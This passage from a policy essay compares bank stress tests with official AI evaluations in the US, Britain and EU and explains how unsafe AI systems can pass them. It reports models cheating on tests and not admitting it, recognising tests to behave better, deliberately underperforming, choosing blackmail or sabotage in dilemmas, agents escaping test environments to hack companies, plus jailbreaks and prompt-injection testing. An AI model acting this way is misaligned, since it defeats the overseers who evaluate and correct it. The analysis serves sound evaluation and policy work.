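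Harm to the authorities themselves is harder to establish. The EBA replaced CEBS within weeks of the Irish rescue, but the European Commission had proposed the change in September 2009, before any of these passes. Governments later gave the supervision of the largest euro-area banks to the ECB instead of the EBA. Distrust may have contributed, but the EBA also had too few staff and limited legal powers. It still coordinates the European test, and in 2019 the auditors recommended that it use its powers more and ask for more resources, which suggests they did not think its reputation was beyond repair.

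Trust in stress testing as a method seems to have suffered least. After each embarrassment, critics and governments asked for a harsher test, a better-checked one or one run by someone else. In 2026 the ECB had 110 banks do a reverse stress test, in which a bank starts from a given loss and works out which events could cause it. ABBL's *ECB reverse stress test puts geopolitical risk into focus* (2026) reports that most banks produced meaningful scenarios based on their own weaknesses. Reverse testing reduces the danger that a single official scenario misses what threatens a particular bank, though it relies on the bank to be frank.

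Senior supervisors have been less enthusiastic about stress tests than their wide use would suggest. Nouy said the 2018 test was very expensive and yielded too few new insights. Enria credited the EBA's tests with strengthening capital and helping to restore confidence, but in 2018 he called the informative value of the results "limited" because supervisors published the results but kept much of their response secret. Claudia Buch, who now chairs the ECB's supervisory board, warned in *Evidence-based supervision* (2025) that tools built on past data may become less useful just when supervisors most need to look ahead. These officials' doubts deserve more weight than their praise because they had strong reasons to defend the tests.

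None of this shows what ordinary depositors believe, and the calm of 2025 is weak evidence of restored trust because banks were very profitable. Publishing results while creditors were already withdrawing money, as they were from Dexia in July 2011, would be a harder trial of that trust. When the pandemic began in March 2020, the EBA postponed that year's test so banks could focus on their operations.

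## What official AI evaluations examine and what people take them to mean

As of December 2026, no authority in the United States, Britain or the European Union certifies general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and AI agents, as safe. American and British agencies test these systems and publish some of the results, while EU law requires developers to test their own. China comes closest to official clearance. Its 2023 interim measures require many generative AI services offered to the public to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, but registration permits a service to operate, and much of the assessment concerns prohibited content.

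A bank stress test produces a capital ratio, which readers can compare with a pass mark even if the authority does not supply one. Official AI evaluations have no equivalent. They mostly compare one model with another, leaving readers to decide whether being better than the last model is good enough.

### Testing by agreement in the United States

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that evaluators can measure what a model can do and not just how often it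 refuses.

A bad result has no automatic consequence. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" but contains no mention of a pass mark or a power to stop a release, and no commitment to publish the results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

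The evaluations also cover a narrow range of risks. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which gives CAISI a new name, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to concentrate on. Even a well-run evaluation of these risks would not show a hospital whether a model will recommend the wrong dose of a drug.

A second American process began with the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June. It directed agencies to build a classified method for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners.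 The label means that a model is powerful, so it is closer to a warning than to a pass. The order also bars reading its section on this process as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Outsiders cannot tell how models are tested under the White House's voluntary framework. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework but disclosed neither the text nor the testing metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials told a handful of companies the next day that they would not publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI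 Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. Critics of the European bank tests could at least dispute the scenario, because CEBS and the EBA had published it.

It also became uncertain whether CAISI would keep publishing its own reports. Gizmodo reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing but expected it to keep testing internally. If the instruction ever applied to all its findings, it did not last long, because CAISI released findings on two Chinese models in July. In August, Representative Khanna (2026) complained about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on content manipulation by Chinese models.

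### Testing by goodwill in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, has tested many leading models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. It depends on developers to grant access and to respond to what it finds.

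In September 2026 that goodwill began to fail. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Two weeks later, Kelly (2026) covered reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get new models from either company. Anyone who knows only that "the government tests frontier models" would assume it had tested these models too. People could have made the same mistake about Anglo Irish Bank in 2010, which was not in the European stress test sample.

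UK AISI publishes selected research, often as comparisons. It states on its website that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This comparison is useful to a government planning its defences, but it doesn't establish whether a company should install either model.

### Legal duties in Europe and proposals for private verifiers

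The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than American or British practice by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, to reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The developer chooses and runs most of the tests. The European Commission can demand access to a model, evaluate it itself, fine the developer and order the model off the market. A developer that meets these requirements does not receive an official statement that its model is safe.

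The Act does provide for something like a certificate for a different kind of product, AI systems with sensitive uses such as recruitment or credit scoring. These systems need a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of them, the provider does the check itself, signs a declaration that the system is "in conformity with this Regulation", and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. Suppose a software firm builds a credit-scoring tool on a general-purpose model. Its declaration covers the tool for that purpose, but a bank that buys the tool could easily take the mark as approval of the underlying model and use that model elsewhere.

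Some proposals would have approved private bodies do the checking. California's bill SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate such bodies, and developers they certified would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This approach is attractive because specialists might keep up with the technology better than a legislature can, and because developers would have a reason to seek certification voluntarily.

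The liability defence also gives developers a financial reason to seek a certificate. If a developer expects to pay $50 million in damages and certification would defeat 80% of the claims by value, the certificate is worth $40 million to the developer even if it contains almost no information about safety. A verifier that charges $1 million would lose that fee by being strict, and the developer could try a more lenient one. A court would also have to give the certificate some weight as evidence of safety, whatever disclaimers the verifier had printed on it.

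Another proposal avoids this incentive. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Liu would have federally funded research centres assess the models. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from those models' developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would make the designation more reliable, but it would still cover only cyber capability.

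### From test to finding: the case of GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its evaluation on 8 July and published it on 17 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method in enough detail for readers to trace a finding to the test behind it.

CAISI needed no agreement with the developer. It downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. The results therefore describe a downloaded copy, and CAISI warns that they could differ for someone using the model through Z.ai's own service.

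CAISI measured hacking ability with ExploitBench, a public test containing 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets the vulnerable software and the patch that repairs it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 possible steps, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code, that the model achieves across all the tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

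CAISI then combined scores from different tests with a statistical model borrowed from school examinations. Each AI model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. On the scale CAISI uses in its charts, another 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, which raises a 50% chance to about 91%. GLM-5.2's fitted ability on cyber tasks is close to Opus 4.6's, which is why CAISI found that the two have similar cyber capabilities.

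The safeguard tests gave less uniform results. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added a published jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks without any stated malicious purpose. Someone who saw only the first result would think the safeguards were fairly good. CAISI reported both, and its summary leads with the worse one: "GLM-5.2’s safeguards allow assistance with agentic cyber exploit development."

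CAISI also tested whether an attacker could take over GLM-5.2 while it was working as an assistant, by hiding instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. The model did less well when CAISI used an automated search to find new attacks, which covered only one malicious task and one hiding place. It held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models, and such cautious wording is appropriate because the test was so narrow.

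The short summary on CAISI's website (CAISI, 2026) keeps the main caveat, that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. It includes no overall grade or advice on whether to use the model.

### The words of official findings

Other published conclusions are similarly limited. The table also includes a government decision about two American models because it attracted far more attention than any of the test reports.

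| Subject | Official wording |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek models, September 2025 | "far more susceptible to jailbreaking attacks than U.S. models" |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | "probably the most capable open-weight AI model when it was released" |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | An export licence is "no longer required" |

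NIST (2025) found that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The rate for American models was much lower, but at 8% they still complied with about one request in twelve.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the two agencies' joint evaluation of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechInformed reported that in a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies added that someone had to direct the model and give it initial access to the network. The test measured only how much damage the model could do in one kind of attack, though a careless reader might take a weaker model's lower score to mean that it is safer.

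### How Fable 5 came to be "approved"

The clearest case of testing turning into clearance involves Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 with Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both down for everyone.

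The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards before the launch. According to Anthropic, these tests had shown the safeguards to be substantially more effective than those of any earlier model, and nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of tasks. It acknowledged that someone probably would eventually.

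The developer cited official testing as a reason to leave the model on the market, while another part of the same government was ordering restrictions on it. Both positions can be reasonable, because a model can have the best safeguards so far and still be too dangerous to release. The earlier testing had not committed anyone in Washington to accepting Fable 5.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The 99% figure covers only that technique. The post gives no test design or CAISI figures for the broader judgement, which is in Anthropic's words and is much stronger than "appears potentially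 more robust".

When the department lifted the controls on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further, writing that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In his formal letter to the company, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he said only that exporting the models no longer needed a licence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* described the decision as a clearance in its headline, but also reported that Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments. Those commitments concern future conduct and are not a finding about the model, and Axios noted that it was unclear what changes had satisfied the department.

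People had also read the original order loosely, as a finding that the models were unsafe. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that the government had "essentially" said the models were not safe for public consumption. According to Anthropic, however, the letter of 12 June gave no specific details of the security concern. Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

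Both sides had reasons to prefer the reassuring version. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the risk of another shutdown as a threat to those plans. Lutnick could present a confusing episode as careful supervision. Good results from the 2010 bank tests had similarly suited both finance ministers and the banks.

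The word "approved" was already being used to describe customers. A few days earlier, the administration had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). One of those partners could easily tell its own clients that it used a government-approved model, even though the government had approved the partner, not the model.

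### Buyers and legislators

There is less evidence about buyers. NIST says CAISI has an agreement to support AI evaluation during procurement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. This shows that official testing is about to influence purchases, but not that any buyer has relied too heavily on a test. An evaluation designed around a buyer's needs could well be more informative than one about chemical weapons.

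Legislators sometimes treat a comparison between models as a judgment of whether they are safe. In a letter of 30 June, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd praised CAISI's work on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models because it helps businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Avoiding a model that complies with 94% of malicious requests is sensible, but a business that hears one group of models called "unsafe" may infer that the models they were compared with are safe, which CAISI never claimed.

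### Whether the testers are to blame

One can argue that none of this is the testers' fault. The UK institute calls itself "a research organisation" on the page that carries *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). CAISI hedges its reports, discloses unfavourable results and awards no passes. The executive order explicitly disclaims licensing. If a company or newspaper presents this as approval, the remedy is to correct them. Blaming the researchers might only persuade them to publish less, so everyone would know less about models that are on sale anyway.

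This defence is convincing for the published reports, and it would be unfair to accuse CAISI of giving Z.ai a misleading pass. CAISI was more careful about GLM-5.2 than CEBS was in 2010, when CEBS followed its cautions by saying that the results suggested "a rather strong resilience".

The defence is weaker for tests that the public cannot see. When Dexia cited its stress-test result, analysts could look up the tables and recalculate. But a customer who reads Anthropic's report that CAISI researchers find its safeguards extraordinarily strong has no official document to check it against. CAISI could provide one by publishing a few sentences whenever a developer cites its work, even if the details must stay secret for security reasons.

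It is weakest for Lutnick. He heads the department that contains CAISI, and he chose the word "approve" four weeks after the president had signed an order disclaiming any preclearance system. A customer could understandably have concluded from his post that the government had checked Fable 5 and found it safe, although the licence letter does not support that conclusion.

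## How an unsafe AI system can pass an official evaluation

Even a careful official finding can make people too confident in an AI system. Official evaluations set no pass mark, so in practice a system passes when testers report something reassuring, such as that it could not complete an attack or that it refused harmful requests. An unsafe system can pass for the same reasons that weak banks do: mild conditions, unverified data, an omitted risk, or testers who never examined that system. Unlike a bank's loans, an AI system may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

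### Testers with fewer resources than attackers

Lenient stress tests used mild scenarios that left out losses a real crisis would have caused. Similarly, an AI tester who gives a model less time, money or equipment than a determined user would underestimates its abilities. Suppose a model completes a cyberattack in 1% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try ten times has a 90% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who lets it try 500 times has a 99% chance of at least one.

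In a cyber test, a model usually works through a scaffold, software that lets it issue commands and keeps track of its progress. A better scaffold can raise the same model's score substantially, so *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which used one simple scaffold, presents its scores as a conservative lower bound.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, gives an example. One danger scenario in Meta's safety framework is a model that can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. But the testers did not build a realistic corporate network, and they gave the model only two basic command-line tools. They acknowledge that the limited tools may have hidden some of its abilities. They still judged the cyber risk "moderate" because the model did no better than other open models. Even if that comparison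 is fair, it can't show what any of these models could do with better tools.

Extra resources sometimes help a model less than expected. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measured how spending affected results on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Success generally rose with the budget, but GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points when allowed to spend more than $0.80 per challenge, because most of the challenges it solved cost less than that. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), doubling one model's text allowance barely improved its Cybench results, even though it had used up the original allowance on about 81% of the challenges it failed. To find out whether such limits make a test too lenient, testers have to loosen them and see what changes.

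Bank supervisors can simulate a recession without putting anyone out of work, but testing an AI system under realistic conditions can be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used this access to act against real people and systems outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October with tighter limits on internet access. The limits were a responsible choice, but they may also make the tests milder than a real attack.

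### Relying on the developer

The European Banking Authority relied on banks and national supervisors for its data. AI testers similarly rely on developers for access to a model, a description of its safeguards and some test results that outsiders cannot reproduce. If a developer reports that its filter stops 99% of harmful requests but the true figure is 95%, then 500 of every 10,000 harmful requests would get through instead of 100. A tester who accepts the developer's figure without checking it makes the same mistake as a supervisor who accepts a bank's loan values without checking them.

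Official testers do not always get the access they need. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined whether models had considered the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them. The institute had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

Evaluators cannot rely on a model to report its own cheating. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat in some of the cyber tests. When researchers asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

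Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so it would tend to raise a false alarm in a test of dangerous abilities. But it produces a misleading pass when the test is meant to show that a model can do a job properly, such as checking the security of a company's software.

AISI checks its test records by hand and, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected its published results. Cheating did significantly affect an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. Checking records takes time, and AISI warns that faster releases may leave outside testers too little time to verify their findings.

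### Harms outside the test

Dexia passed its 2011 stress test because the test left out the risk that its lenders would withdraw their funding. An AI evaluation can similarly test a model in conversation and leave out what happens when it controls equipment. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured how much this omission matters, using eleven tasks that each combine an innocent instruction with a hidden danger. In one, a colleague asks a laboratory robot to put everything that needs to stay cold into the fridge. The fridge is only for reagents, but one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture.

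Alt gave six models the same information in six settings, which ranged from a chat question about an imaginary robot to step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm. If a model refused, the operator pushed back up to three times. Including cases in which a model gave in, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate of unsafe behavior rose from 2% in chat to 80% outside it. It was as safe as OpenAI's models in chat, so an evaluation confined to chat would have been very reassuring. In 73% of the unsafe cases, the models had pointed out the hazard before acting, so ignorance does not explain most of the failures. The models put a knife into a child's toy box in only 4 of 240 cases when they had to give a single answer, but in 69 of 120 when they controlled the robot step by step.

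The rise came from the three open-weight models. Alt found no measurable increase in the other three, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, which the companies offer only through their own services. Some models that behave well in chat also behave well in robots, but testers cannot know which ones without testing them there. The experiment was small and Alt works for a robotics company, so the exact percentages should carry less weight than the size of the gap.

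*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests a cause for a similar gap in Claude 4, an earlier Anthropic model. Nearly all of Claude 4's training examples of harmless behaviour were conversations in which the model had no tools. Such training had been enough for chatbots, but it did not teach the model how to behave when it acted on its own. A developer that trains and tests mainly in chat can therefore fail to address a risk in training and then fail to detect it in testing.

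Tests of a single agent can also miss what several agents do together. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing in only one language leaves another gap, because a model's refusal of a dangerous request in English is only weak evidence that it would refuse the same request in Swahili.

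### Systems that nobody tested

The agents in the Hugging Face attack also show the danger of untested systems. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) covered OpenAI's disclosure in July. According to Hiscott and colleagues, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. If a model can do this during development, a government test shortly before release comes too late.

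Developers already use AI internally on a large scale. ai-monitor's German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarises the figures in AISI's November letter to the prime minister. OpenAI says its average researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents each working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. About 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's internal platform. This official account again depends partly on what the companies chose to report.

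A test result can also go out of date when the developer releases a new version, which may behave quite differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.1 took an improper shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. The rate fell in this case, but it could rise with a later release.

Modified copies are the hardest for official evaluations to cover, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model and share the result, and no authority can examine every copy. These copies matter more as open models catch up with closed ones. UK AISI now finds that open models lag by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If official testers find that a closed model has dangerous hacking skills but strong safeguards, an open model with similar skills may be available within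 about half a year, and its users can remove the safeguards.

### How much 1,000 clean trials can prove

AI testers have a great advantage over bank supervisors because they can run the same system thousands of times, whereas a bank has only one balance sheet. But a system that passes every run of a large test can still fail many times after release.

Suppose a model goes through 1,000 independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^1,000. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, testers conventionally set this chance to 5%:

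(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/1,000, or 0.3%

If a model completes 1,000 test trials without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, because with any higher rate, at least 95% of such tests would have produced one or more failures. Over ten million uses, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 30,000 failures. This is an upper limit rather than a forecast, since the model might never fail at all. To lower the limit to one failure per million uses, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

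Repeating the same questions helps less than it seems to. If testers ask 100 questions ten times each and the model always repeats its answers, they have only 100 independent trials. If they see no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 3%, or 300,000 failures in ten million uses. Alt ran each of eleven tasks ten times but, in the main statistical comparisons, treated the tasks as independent, not the individual runs. At the same confidence level, a model that passed eleven independent tasks could still fail up to 24% of tasks of that kind.

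The calculation is also valid only if real use resembles the trials. Suppose a model never fails in conversation but fails 80% of the time when it controls equipment, and that 1% of its real uses involve equipment. Testers who try only conversations will see no failures, however many trials they run. The true overall failure rate is 0.8%, or 80,000 failures in ten million uses, more than double the supposed limit of 30,000.

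*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026), a study by NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, says that AI often performs worse in real use than in the laboratory. The researchers suspect that unrealistic test scenarios are part of the reason, but admit that the most compelling examples are hard to cite because practitioners discuss them at workshops and seldom publish them. They asked financial specialists about their uses of AI and turned six of them into 107 detailed test scenarios. This makes a test more realistic, but a tester who wants an overall failure rate also needs to know how often each situation occurs.

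An AI system can pass a test of randomly chosen requests and still be unsafe, because malicious users do not choose their requests at random. If only one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards, 1,000 random trials will almost certainly miss it. But once someone finds that request and publishes it, anyone can use it. Random sampling is a reasonable way to estimate the rate of accidents in ordinary use, but to estimate the danger of misuse, testers have to search for weaknesses as an attacker would.

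### Models that recognise a test

An AI model might behave better during a test if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested. A bank's managers also know about a stress test, and some American banks bought hedges to suit the official scenario, but the test does not lead borrowers to repay more of their loans.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with two co-authors from AISI, gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

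These scores are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate, because the researchers asked the question directly and a model in ordinary use may never consider it. Other figures show what models do unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test rose from 20% to 80% during training. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider the possibility without believing it or acting differently.

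Evaluation awareness is weaker in small models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on modest equipment. On the same kind of score, 24 of them beat chance and the best reached 71%, compared with 82% for people in an earlier study. When the researchers removed exam-like formatting as a clue, the best score dropped to 62%. But larger open models are catching up. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

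Because formatting matters, testers may be able to make their tests harder to recognise. In early versions of the robot experiment, models often suspected a test when they met a hazard straight away, so Alt put one or two routine tasks first.

Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, could let an unsafe model pass an evaluation it would otherwise almost certainly fail. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes for real use and never in those it recognises as tests. To pass, it must complete 100 test runs without misbehaving. If it recognises none of the tests, its chance of passing is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If it recognises 90% of them, it misbehaves in only 1% of runs, and its chance of passing rises to 37%. At 99% recognition, the chance is 90%. A pass is then weak evidence of safety, because unsafe models pass almost as often as safe ones.

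#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line announcing that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative, since it took only a couple of days, and the main comparison covers a single added line.

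In other experiments, Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests. The models complied with 18% of the plain requests, 13% of those that mentioned a grader, and 12% of those presented as a real situation. These results do not show models simply behaving well for an examiner, because saying the situation was real also reduced compliance.

OpenAI also found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but giving it the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands a test can therefore look less safe than it is. Evaluation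 awareness makes official results less reliable, but it doesn't always make them too favourable.

A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that watching a model's behaviour can prove that it has an ability, but can prove that it lacks one only if the model cooperates, because a capable model can imitate an incapable one. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, a January 2026 summary of AISI's evidence by the law firm CMS, reports that some models could underperform on purpose when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet of their doing so spontaneously. The theoretical possibility is therefore no reason to assume that every poor score is deliberate.

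#### Oversight after release

If a test cannot show how a model will behave, developers can still monitor the model while people use it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published on 2 December, found that many of the properties this monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. The findings come largely from AISI's own tests of models before release, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026). An authority might reasonably accept an imperfect test if it believed later monitoring would catch the problems the test missed. The December findings make that belief harder to justify without a separate test of the monitoring.

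### Training for the test

A good score can mislead even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested, because the developer may have trained it on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues studied this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of these tests on average.

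The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate dropped to about 3%, and with a larger set of such examples to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Anyone who saw only the first test would have thought Anthropic had nearly solved the problem.

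Training on such cases also brought the blackmail rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released, close to zero. But in situations unlike those in its training, the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Similarly, the American banks' hedges improved their test results more than their safety in a real downturn.

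Training can also produce improvements that carry over. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This worked just as well on the original test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and led to better results in the audits. The same low score can therefore mean different things depending on how the developer achieved it. Official testers can ask what the training contained, but they have few ways to check the answer.

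### Dangers that imperfect tests have found

Most of the faults described above weaken good results much more than bad ones, so when the result is bad, a flawed test is clearly better than none. If a model completes an attack with poor tools and a small budget, better tools would not make it any safer. If it gives dangerous advice in English, it is unsafe however it behaves in other languages.

Official tests have also led to repairs. In one of AISI's cyber evaluations, a configuration error had made the task impossible. According to AISI, the model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert, and AISI strengthened its defences. The model did no damage, but the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. After the later incident involving real people, AISI also began to monitor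 its evaluations as they run.

Those repairs were to the testers' own systems. There is less direct evidence that official tests have made the models themselves safer. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, though every system they tested was still vulnerable. The government says AISI worked with companies to strengthen safeguards, but the companies had their own reasons to improve them, and the figure doesn't show how much official testing contributed.

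Cheating has apparently become rarer too. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it examined had tried to cheat. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to do so. Developers may have fixed a fault that testers had pointed out. But Fable 5.2 cheated much less when its instructions mentioned a benchmark, so part of the improvement might disappear outside tests. To find out, researchers would have to measure cheating in work that the models have no reason to mistake for a test.

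## What an AI safety certificate can responsibly claim

An authority that wants to certify an AI system despite these testing faults could learn from bank supervisors' mistakes. But belief in a test result affects a bank differently than it affects an AI system, and this changes which lessons apply.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

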